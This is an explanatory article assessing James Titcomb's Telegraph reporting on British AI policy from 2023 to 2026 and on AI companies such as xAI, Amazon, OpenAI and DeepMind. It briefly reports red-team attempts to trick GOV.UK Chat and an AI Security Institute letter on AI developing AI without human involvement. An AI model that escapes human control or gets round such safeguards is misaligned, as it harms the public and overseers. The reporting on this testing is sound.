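# James Titcomb's reporting on AI companies and UK AI policy

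## Who is James Titcomb, and which British AI policies was he covering?

James Titcomb is a British journalist who has spent most of his career at The Telegraph, a national daily newspaper with a conservative editorial line. He writes about technology, including the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the British government's efforts to promote and regulate it. The government changed its AI policy several times between 2023 and 2026, under three prime ministers, so his reporting is hard to judge without knowing what ministers had decided at the time.

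### Career

Titcomb was a reporter at City AM, a free London business newspaper, before he joined The Telegraph as a business reporter. He did that job for two years, and went on to be the paper's technology news editor and then its technology editor. This history comes from Roush (2021), in *Titcomb, Silicon Valley bureau chief for Telegram, becoming tech editor*, a notice on an American trade site for business journalists. ("Telegram" in the headline is a slip for Telegraph.)

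In 2018 The Telegraph set up a technology desk of 12 people, with the stated aim of becoming the leading British publisher of technology journalism. It also opened a San Francisco bureau, which it called its biggest-ever foreign deployment. According to Tobitt's *Telegraph announces six new hires for technology team*, the paper promoted Titcomb from technology editor in London to Silicon Valley bureau chief, in charge of five journalists. He started in August 2018 and returned to London as technology editor in June 2021, his last confirmed post.

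Titcomb had spent nearly three years running a bureau near the headquarters of OpenAI, Google and Meta before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The release made large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce and process language) a subject for general newspapers. He had been back in London for 21 months when ministers published their main plan for regulating AI in March 2023.

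### What a technology editor does, and what kinds of article carry a byline

A technology editor typically chooses which technology stories to pursue, assigns them to reporters and answers to a more senior editor. Many also report and write columns, and the duties vary from paper to paper. When The Times hired Katie Prescott from the BBC as technology business editor, for example, Newsworks, the marketing body for British newspapers, announced that she would cover business technology news, write a weekly column and report to the paper's business editor.

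At The Telegraph in 2018, the work was split further. Tobitt lists a head of the technology desk, responsible for all the paper's technology journalism, and a separate news editor under him. Titcomb's title therefore doesn't show how much of the coverage he commissioned, and it would be a mistake to credit him with every technology story in the paper. An article's byline, which names its author, is a better guide to his work.

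Some bylined articles are exclusives, which are stories that one outlet has and its competitors do not. In politics and business, exclusives often rely on unnamed sources or leaked documents, usually signalled by phrases like "sources said" or "documents seen by The Telegraph". The reporter knows who the source is, but readers do not, and they mostly cannot check the story until something happens in public. Sources also have their own reasons to talk. An adviser may want to see how voters react to a plan before the minister commits to it, while an official who dislikes the plan may hope that publicity will stop it.

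This makes it hard to judge later whether exclusives about government plans were accurate. A story that ministers are considering a policy can be accurate even if they never adopt it, so a dropped plan is only weak evidence that the reporter was wrong. Later confirmation of the plan is stronger evidence that the reporter was right, especially if the original story included a sum of money or a date that the reporter probably couldn't have guessed.

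A report of an announcement begins with something already public, such as a press release or a speech. Tobitt's piece on the technology desk is an example, since The Telegraph had announced the hires itself. Several outlets usually cover an announcement on the same day, and anyone can compare an article with the original, so errors are easy to find. But getting such a report right shows little about the reporter's sources. The reporter's own contribution is the background and the choice of what to put first.

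In a comment piece, the writer argues for a view under their own name. The facts should be right, and the rest is the writer's opinion. Newspapers also print unsigned leading articles, which give the paper's view, so The Telegraph's are not evidence of what Titcomb thinks. Headlines are poor evidence too, because someone other than the reporter usually writes them.

### British AI policy from 2023 to 2026

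These years included the government's £100m chip purchase, its chatbot GOV.UK Chat and its dispute with the creative industries over copyright. The longest-running question in AI policy was whether Britain needed an AI law and, if so, which systems it should cover.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government gave its answer on 29 March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. (A white paper is a formal statement of policy proposals, often a step towards legislation.) Ministers proposed no new AI law for the time being and no new regulator. They asked existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner for personal data, to apply five principles within their own fields:

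- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision

The principles had no legal force. Ministers said that they might later place a duty on regulators to take account of them.

There is a reasonable case for this design, because a medicines regulator knows far more about the risks of a diagnostic tool than a new AI regulator would. *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, the policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, grants that the approach is adaptable and close to the context in which people use AI. But it objects that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical staff to do the job. It also argues that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models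 at a given time, may need a more central approach. One general-purpose model can be built into products in dozens of sectors, and the white paper gave no sectoral regulator the task of examining the model itself. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, 15 days before ministers published the white paper.

Ministers moved to fill that gap within weeks, without legislating. In April 2023 they announced a taskforce with an initial £100m of funding, and in June they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. They first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, then renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Hogarth recruited researchers to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon. The taskforce was a research team inside government and could not order a company to do anything.

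Sunak then hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In the Bletchley declaration, governments accepted that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, and agreed to study the risks together. The main diplomatic achievement was that both the United States and China signed. The declaration contained no binding rules and did not name existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, although much of the press coverage around the summit was about that risk.

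At the summit Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which replaced the taskforce as the government body that tests frontier AI. Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was voluntary, and AISI had no power to demand access or block a release. In a debate on 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords cited the summit, the 28 countries that signed the declaration and the founding of AISI as evidence of the Conservatives' commitment to safety, but also described AI as an "unregulated technology" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

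On 6 February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. It kept the approach of relying on existing regulators, gave them £10m to build expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. Ministers now accepted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems would probably face binding requirements at some point, but wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

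Labour proposed to go faster. Its manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Campaigners inside the party later quoted this pledge back at it, as in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after Labour won, said more specifically that Labour would turn the voluntary codes for frontier AI into law and require the companies to release their safety data. His remarks appear in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*.

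The promise was aimed at a few developers and would have left most businesses that use AI alone. The Tony Blair Institute, relying on media reports, described a draft bill that would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers do not run day to day. No such bill reached Parliament. Exclusives are hard to score in cases like this, because the press reports may well have been accurate about what officials were drafting.

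On 14 February 2025, before AISI got any new powers, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. He explained that it should concentrate on serious security-related risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and said that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. He also tied the change to the government's plans for economic growth. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would stay the same. In a debate on 10 December 2025, however, one MP complained that ministers had moved the remit from safety to security and asked them to give the two equal weight, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

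Meanwhile, the bill faced further delays. The government was still preparing to consult on it at the end of August 2025, when the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, set out five tests for the legislation. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) summarised them. By December ministers had still not introduced the bill, which the LabourList article attributed to "competing priorities".

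Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A week later, Britain had still not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026). Burnham preferred his own international plan, and told the United Nations General Assembly that month that Britain could be an "honest broker" for one set of global principles on frontier AI. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, as Hits Radio's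 *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* noted. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as unable to agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November 2026, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read aloud parts of a letter he had received from AISI the day before. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It said it was highly uncertain whether AI could come to build better AI with no human involvement, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The letter is relevant to the argument over AISI's new name because loss of human control is a safety problem in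 the older sense, and the institute was evidently still working on it 21 months after the change, although one letter cannot show how it divided its staff and money.

Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham said that he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

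- humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the companies.

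Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that when MPs asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. The argument for that order is that common rules would reach the leading developers better than a British law alone, because those developers are mostly American and Chinese and sell in many countries. But the plan depends on governments that may refuse, especially Trump's, and the target date for agreement is the G20 summit in November 2027. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive AI legislation. Ministers replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, much as Sunak's ministers had in March 2023.

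Burnham conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. At the start of December 2026, the government had set no date for a bill.

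## What did he report about the British government's AI plans, and what came of it?

In the weeks before the Bletchley summit, The Telegraph published two exclusives about the Sunak government's AI plans. The first said that the government would spend up to £100m on AI chips, and the second that it was developing a chatbot for GOV.UK, the government's website. The first story was nearly right about the number of chips, but the eventual cost was much higher than it reported. The chatbot took another two and a half years to reach the public, and by then it ran on a different company's model.

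It is unclear whether Titcomb wrote either story. The outlets that picked them up credited The Telegraph without naming a reporter, so the stories are better evidence about the newspaper's technology coverage than about his own reporting.

### The £100m chip order

The chip story appeared on 20 August 2023. Rosenvinge (2023) summarised it in *PRESS* the same morning for the news agency Alliance News. Officials had talked to Nvidia, AMD and Intel about equipment for a national AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. UK Research and Innovation, the body that distributes public money for science, was leading the effort. The most specific claim was that an order from Nvidia for up to 5,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most used to train and run large AI models) was at an advanced stage.

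Rosenvinge's summary names no official and hedges the claim about the Nvidia order with the word "believed". But the story gave a sum, a supplier and a quantity, all of which later events could contradict.

An order of that size would have made a big difference to British researchers but little difference to commercial competition in AI. An independent review had found in March 2023 that the researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then a standard GPU for AI work. According to Rosenvinge's account of the Telegraph report, training the latest version of ChatGPT had taken as many as 25,000 Nvidia chips. All the users of the British resource would have shared a fifth of that number.

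According to Carter's *UK to Spend £100M on Chip Procurement Amid AI Computing Race*, a science department spokesperson said that the money for the AI Research Resource was part of a £900m investment in computing from the spring Budget, and that nobody had yet decided who would supply the hardware. This did not rule out advanced talks with Nvidia, since officials can be far into talks before anyone signs a contract. The spokesperson also did not dispute the £100m.

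The Guardian then found an official who appeared to know about the purchase and complained that £100m was far too low compared with what the European Union, the United States and China were spending. Alongside the complaint, Carter cited the roughly $50bn that the United States had pledged to its chip industry and the €43bn pledged by the EU. Those sums are a poor comparison, because they were meant to build up domestic chip industries, while Britain was buying finished chips for a research computer. Still, the official had a point, because £100m spread over 5,000 GPUs comes to £20,000 each, which would leave little or nothing for the networking, cooling and building that a supercomputer also needs.

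Within eleven weeks, at the Bletchley summit, the government raised the budget of the AI Research Resource from £100m to £300m. Of this, £225m went to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each combining a GPU with a conventional processor. Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge, used Intel's GPUs, which fits the report that officials had been talking to more than one manufacturer.

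The Telegraph was right about the main supplier, and its "up to 5,000" was within about 9% of the number of GPUs bought for Isambard-AI. It was also right about the budget as of August, since ministers themselves gave £100m as the earlier figure. The finished machine cost about £41,000 per chip, roughly twice what the August numbers implied. A reader who took £100m as the price of 5,000 working GPUs would have been badly misled, though more by the government's budget than by the reporting.

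Isambard-AI came fully into service in July 2025, but the wider programme had a setback before then. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3bn of computing projects that it said its predecessor had left unfunded, including £500m for the AI Research Resource. It reversed course the next year. The computing plan of July 2025 set aside £1bn to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, and the AI Hardware Plan of June 2026 came to £1.1bn. These totals cover whole programmes and are only loosely comparable with a chip order, but each is at least ten times the sum that The Telegraph reported, and the official who spoke to The Guardian looks more right now than in 2023.

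### GOV.UK Chat

The chatbot story followed on 28 October 2023, four days before the summit. According to the summary by Mezha.Media, a technology news site, the government was testing a service called GOV.UK Chat, built on OpenAI technology, and might offer it to the public if the tests went well. Officials would encourage users not to enter private information. The Telegraph also raised the fear that the government would use the chatbot to steer taxpayers away from its phone lines.

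It is unclear how the paper got the story. Mezha.Media attributed the news to Sunak himself. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) listed it among the announcements made before the summit, alongside a £118m package for AI skills. Sunak was about to host a meeting on the dangers of AI and had an obvious reason to want coverage of its benefits, so a deliberate briefing is quite possible, but there is no proof of one.

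The Government Digital Service, the team that runs GOV.UK, soon confirmed the Telegraph story by publishing *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* on 18 January 2024. It described a chatbot called GOV.UK Chat, and the lead data scientist told a reader that the chatbot's answers came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The team had built its first prototype in July 2023, three months before the Telegraph story.

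Two details in the coverage were inaccurate. The Telegraph's headline described a chatbot for Britons "to pay taxes and access pensions", but GOV.UK Chat only answers questions and cannot take a payment or look up anyone's pension. Mezha.Media wrote that the chatbot would be trained on the GOV.UK website, but the Government Digital Service did not train a model. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives them to a language model with instructions to answer from them. A system that searches the site can pick up changes to tax rates and benefit rules without anyone retraining the model.

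#### The trials

The 2023 experiment had five phases. The first three took place inside government and included red teaming, in which colleagues tried to make the system misbehave. About a dozen users took part in the fourth, and the team invited 1,000 people to the fifth. Of the 157 who completed a survey, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied.

The experts who checked a sample of answers were less pleased. The answers were less accurate than the team thought GOV.UK required, and in a few cases the chatbot presented invented information as fact. The Government Digital Service also noticed that some users discounted the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. This is a problem for any official chatbot, because the reputation that attracts people also makes them less likely to check its answers.

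The next version used OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and a smaller variant of it. In November 2024 the team began offering it to people who use GOV.UK to run a business, through links on selected pages and a waiting list (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). This web pilot drew 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. In a second pilot, in the GOV.UK phone app, 641 users asked 2,670 questions over four weeks.

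The team reported on both in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors passed an answer only if it met all the requirements for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. The chatbot now answered 88% of the questions within its scope, partly because it could ask users to clarify what they meant. Users made 508 attempts to trick it into giving harmful or inappropriate answers, and the team said its safeguards had stopped them all.

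Satisfaction was less impressive. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023 despite much better models. The Government Digital Service had only 45 responses, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so satisfaction might have risen or fallen undetected. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which may have held satisfaction down, since testers were happier when the team simulated a faster service.

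#### From OpenAI to Anthropic

At some point between the two pilots, the government changed supplier. GOV.UK Chat now runs on Claude models from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, through Amazon's cloud service. The product manager, Sam Dub, told a reader that the team had tested several models, including open-source ones, and chosen the most accurate one that was fast enough. The Telegraph's statement about OpenAI was correct in October 2023 but is now out of date.

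The change also drew a complaint. When the app pilot began in October 2025, *UK government's flawed chatbot sows doubt around AI sovereignty and trust* (Hersey, 2025) pointed out that the chatbot seemed to rely entirely on American technology and run in Ireland, although ministers had presented the deal with Anthropic as part of an effort to strengthen Britain's control over its own AI. But the chatbot had depended on American suppliers since the first prototype. If anything, the change shows that the government can replace one model with another, which gives it some protection against being tied to a single company but doesn't reduce its dependence on the United States.

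#### The launch and the first users

The chatbot became available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and benefits, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). AISI had helped test its defences beforehand.

*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week of the launch, so not much more than 1% of them had tried the chatbot. The lack of publicity partly explains the low use. For the app's first anniversary in July, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026) gave a total of more than 600,000 downloads but said only that "thousands" of people were using the chatbot. In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, the team still called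 it experimental. The chatbot is available only in the app, and several readers of the launch announcement asked whether it would also come to the website.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which works on tax problems affecting people with little money, tried the chatbot on common tax questions in the month of the launch. The group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) gives three examples:

- Asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other factors might still require a return. The group thought this a comprehensive answer.
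- Asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, it said no. This was wrong, because the tax system generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, and the giver may owe tax on the gain.
- Asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension would have to repay the winter fuel payment, it replied with a confident no. The charge depends on total taxable income, so someone with other earnings that took them over £35,000 would have to repay. The chatbot did advise checking the threshold, but only further down.

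The group had the impression that accuracy on tax was below the official 90%, though it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The two findings can both be right, because an average across all topics can hide a weak one. Tax is likely to be a weak topic because so many answers depend on facts that the user has not mentioned. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) noted that the chatbot also works from general guidance and does not use the manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. A wrong answer can be expensive, since the taxpayer remains responsible for getting the tax right whatever the chatbot said.

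#### Did it replace the phone lines?

The fear about phone lines was reasonable. In March 2024 HMRC announced that it would close its self-assessment helpline for half of every year and direct callers to its online services, then dropped the plan a day later after an outcry. The plan did not involve GOV.UK Chat, but it showed that officials were willing to do more than encourage people to use a website.

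At the launch, ministers presented the chatbot as an alternative to calling. Their announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI tool*, contrasted it with "a long wait on hold" and claimed that it could answer up to half of callers' questions, when some call centres were taking about 100,000 calls a day. The government also promised in the announcement that helplines would "remain available to those that need it". The consumer organisation Which? likewise said that the chatbot did not aim to replace traditional support lines.

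The Telegraph was therefore right that the government hoped to move people off the phone. The chatbot has not so far left callers with nowhere else to go, but before its official launch GOV.UK Chat was handling only about 300 questions a day, far too few to affect call centres. The promise about helplines will be harder to keep if usage grows and the Treasury starts looking for the savings, and the phrase "those that need it" leaves room for argument over who qualifies.

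### Copyright, where newspapers have a stake

The Telegraph, like every other newspaper, had a financial interest in the dispute over AI and copyright, but it had no obvious one in the chip order or the chatbot.

Much of the text that developers use to train large language models is protected by copyright, and training involves copying it. British law has an exception for computer analysis of protected works in non-commercial research, but a company that trains a commercial model in Britain generally needs the owners' permission. In December 2024 the Labour government consulted on changing this. Its preferred option was a new exception that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out, along with rules requiring developers to disclose more about what they used. The alternatives included requiring a licence in every case and a broad exception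 with no opt-out.

Ministers argued that without legal certainty, developers would train their models in other countries. Writers, musicians and publishers objected mainly that an opt-out would make copyright owners act instead of developers. Under the existing rule a developer must ask permission first, whereas an opt-out would let developers use a work unless its owner refused. The owner would have to find a way of refusing that every developer's software recognises, including for copies that other people have put online. A large publisher might manage that, but a freelance photographer probably could not.

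On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, all the major British newspapers printed the same protest on their front pages. Musicians including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn released an album of recordings of empty studios. The next day, Parliament's culture and technology committees jointly urged the government not to introduce the opt-out, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The campaign worked, at least for now. During the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, peers and MPs pressed ministers into promising a full report on the subject. The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026, acknowledging that most respondents had rejected its preferred option. Left Foot Forward, a left-wing news site, quoted the government as saying that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". Ministers cited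 the objections and continuing uncertainty about the exception's effects. They also proposed to explore a personality right, which could protect people such as actors against imitation by AI.

The government had dropped its preference without choosing a replacement, and Equity, the performers' union, called the decision a "pause". Until Parliament changes the law, commercial developers training in Britain still need permission to use copyrighted work. This suits newspapers, which can charge AI companies for their archives only while that permission is required. The Telegraph's coverage of copyright therefore needs more checking against other sources than its coverage of chips.

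## What has he reported and said about AI companies and the risks of AI?

In a post on X in May 2024, Titcomb bluntly predicted that people would one day find AI companies' spending baffling. He had a good case on the products, at least for ordinary users. It is too early to judge his prediction about spending, because the companies are still spending more. He also commented on Amazon's Alexa in October 2024. A search found no articles under his byline on OpenAI's leadership crisis, Google DeepMind or British AI firms, though he has very likely written about them. It also found no stated position on existential risk from AI.

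### The xAI post

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, had just raised $6bn from investors at a valuation of $24bn. Titcomb wrote that people would look back with "utter bemusement" at companies raising billions for the same Nvidia chips and for language models that most people cannot tell apart.

The post makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. Rival companies might duplicate each other's spending and still end up with very different products. Similar products also don't necessarily mean wasted money. Airlines, for example, buy the same Boeing and Airbus jets and sell almost identical seats, and passengers get lower fares as a result.

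#### Was the spending duplicated?

By September 2024 xAI was running Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. At a commonly quoted price of about $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $3bn, half of what the company had raised in May. Meta, Microsoft and others were buying the same chip in huge numbers. Google was the main exception because it trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, though it still had to pay for those.

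How much of this is waste depends on what the chips are used for. Before it can sell anything, each developer has to pay to train its own model on much the same public text, so that work is duplicated. Running the finished models for customers adds little duplication, because a million questions take about the same computing power whether one company answers them all or five companies share them.

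Executives who defend the spending mostly talk about serving customers. IEEE ComSoc's *AI infrastructure spending boom* reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the company had been "short on capacity for many quarters", and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said new capacity earned money immediately. Both companies rent out computing power, so they have an interest in describing demand as strong. Some of their biggest customers are also AI developers spending investors' money. Still, idle chips would have been the clearest sign that Titcomb was right, and these accounts point to a shortage.

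Better evidence for his view came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6m in chip time. That figure left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, so the real cost was far higher. But DeepSeek had still come close to the leaders for much less than they had spent, which makes it harder to justify spending billions to catch up.

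xAI's backers did well on paper, but their money did not give the company a lasting lead. When SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, the deal reportedly valued it at $250bn, about ten times the 2024 figure. That comparison overstates the gain, since xAI had absorbed the social network X by then and Musk controlled both sides of the deal. In August 2026 Musk was urging SpaceX to catch up with its AI rivals while warning staff at the coding-tool company Cursor that AI was uncontrollable, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Tortured AI Logic Stuns Critics* (2026).

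Some of the people raising and spending the money have since voiced doubts. RTÉ reported that by November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought valuations and spending had become excessive, and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had called AI a bubble. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, saw "elements of irrationality" in the investment. They were worried about the total amount invested rather than Titcomb's concern that everyone was buying the same thing.

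Despite these doubts, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720bn in 2026, mostly on AI data centres. Nvidia was worth less than $3tn when Titcomb wrote his post, and a Fortune headline in October 2026 called it a $5tn company. He set no date for the bemusement he predicted, so it is too early to say that his prediction has failed.

#### Can people tell the models apart?

There was good evidence for this claim when he made it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In May 2024, roughly 40 points separated the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so even in a side-by-side comparison, visitors preferred the leader only about 56% of the time. Five months later, the annual State of AI report found that OpenAI's lead over other companies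 had largely vanished, according to Fortune.

By late 2026 there were large gaps between companies' models on hard tasks. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. Meta's score does not cover another version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta has spent about as heavily on chips as anyone, so the 21-point difference counts against the idea that companies with the same hardware will end up with the same model.

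It doesn't show that most people would notice. Test designers choose hard questions because easy ones don't separate the models, but many everyday requests are easy. Suppose two models handle 90 out of 100 requests equally well, and on the other ten the stronger model succeeds 65% of the time and the weaker one 44%. The weaker model would fail about two more times in every hundred requests. This is only an illustration, since an index score is not a success rate on anyone's real requests. People also care about speed, tone and price, which the score leaves out, and someone who uses only one chatbot never makes the comparison.

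The little evidence from ordinary users points the same way. Satisfaction with GOV.UK Chat hardly changed after the government replaced OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with much newer models, although the later survey was tiny. Google's Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Google could offer it to people who already used its search engine and Android phones, which is a big advantage if they see little difference between chatbots.

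Programmers who give a model a day's work, by contrast, soon find out whether it can finish, and businesses pay a lot for models that can. Titcomb was writing about "most people", and his claim has held up fairly well for them. It was less useful for predicting which companies would make money, because a small group of demanding customers can be worth more than a large group of casual ones.

### Amazon's Alexa

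In October 2024, Titcomb commented on another expensive AI project, Amazon's delayed attempt to rebuild its Alexa voice assistant around a large language model. Amazon had demonstrated the new version in September 2023 but still had not released it.

The original Alexa matched what someone said to one of a fixed set of commands, such as setting a timer, and filled in the details. This was limited but fast and predictable. A language model can follow much looser requests, but it has to pick the right service from a long list and send it a correctly written instruction. If the instruction is slightly wrong, the lights stay off, whereas a chatbot's answer can be oddly worded and still be useful. Amazon had to make the new system flexible without making it worse at the tasks people already relied on Alexa for.

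Amazon unveiled Alexa+ in February 2025, 17 months after the demonstration. It set the price at $19.99 a month, with free access for Prime members, and began gradually letting in American users the following month. It made the service generally available in the United States in February 2026.

Amazon was not short of money or chips, so the case of Alexa+ suggests that buying chips was not the hardest part of making a useful product. It also shows a way to avoid the duplication that Titcomb had complained about in May, since Alexa+ runs partly on Amazon's own models and partly on Claude, from Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor.

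### OpenAI's leadership crisis

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 was one of the biggest stories in the industry during Titcomb's time as technology editor, and reporters had very little information about it. On Friday 17 November, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman. Its announcement, which *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (mjtsai, 2023) quoted the same day, said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

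Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman's return. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that three of the four directors who had removed him left the board: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on under a new chair, Bret Taylor. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that he held "zero ill will" towards Sutskever.

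The board gave no examples, so people came up with their own theories. A popular one was that a research breakthrough had frightened the directors. Later evidence has given that theory little support and has mostly confirmed the vaguely worded announcement.

In May 2024, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty and said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She was defending her own decision, but other accounts support parts of what she said. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book on OpenAI by the journalist Keach Hagey. According to the excerpt, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only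 one. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, also notes confirmation that someone at Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.

Sutskever's evidence came out in 2025, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a memo for the other directors, he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to thezvi in *OpenAI*. The memo has weaknesses as evidence because much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the people involved.

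Sources disagree about whether all this justified Altman's dismissal. thezvi argues in *OpenAI #12* that it did, chiefly because Altman tried to force a director off the board by misrepresenting what other directors had said. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

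The two views overlap. The safety panel mattered to the directors largely because they felt they could not rely on what Altman told them about it, so their complaint was more about honesty than about any particular product. An article from that week that presented the crisis simply as a fight between cautious directors and a commercial chief executive would now need correcting, unlike one that took the board's wording seriously and admitted that the details were missing.

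### Google DeepMind and British AI firms

DeepMind is the best-known AI company founded in Britain, though it has belonged to Google since 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in London in 2010. It had about 6,000 employees in 2025, and reported revenue of £1.33bn and a net profit of £174m for 2024. Those figures are a poor guide to demand for its work, because most of the revenue comes from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

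Any article that describes Hassabis as DeepMind's chief executive has been out of date since 5 August 2026, when he and Pichai told staff that he was giving up the job. He became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory as a senior vice president.

Press accounts of the change differed sharply. Free Press Journal reported that Alphabet had "elevated" Hassabis and relayed Pichai's view that the new structure would speed up the company's AI work. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described a major restructuring after model delays and a series of prominent departures. Five days later, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) added staff exhaustion to these problems. The job titles are not in dispute, but the official account left out the delays,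 which are the more likely reason for the laboratory's change of leadership.

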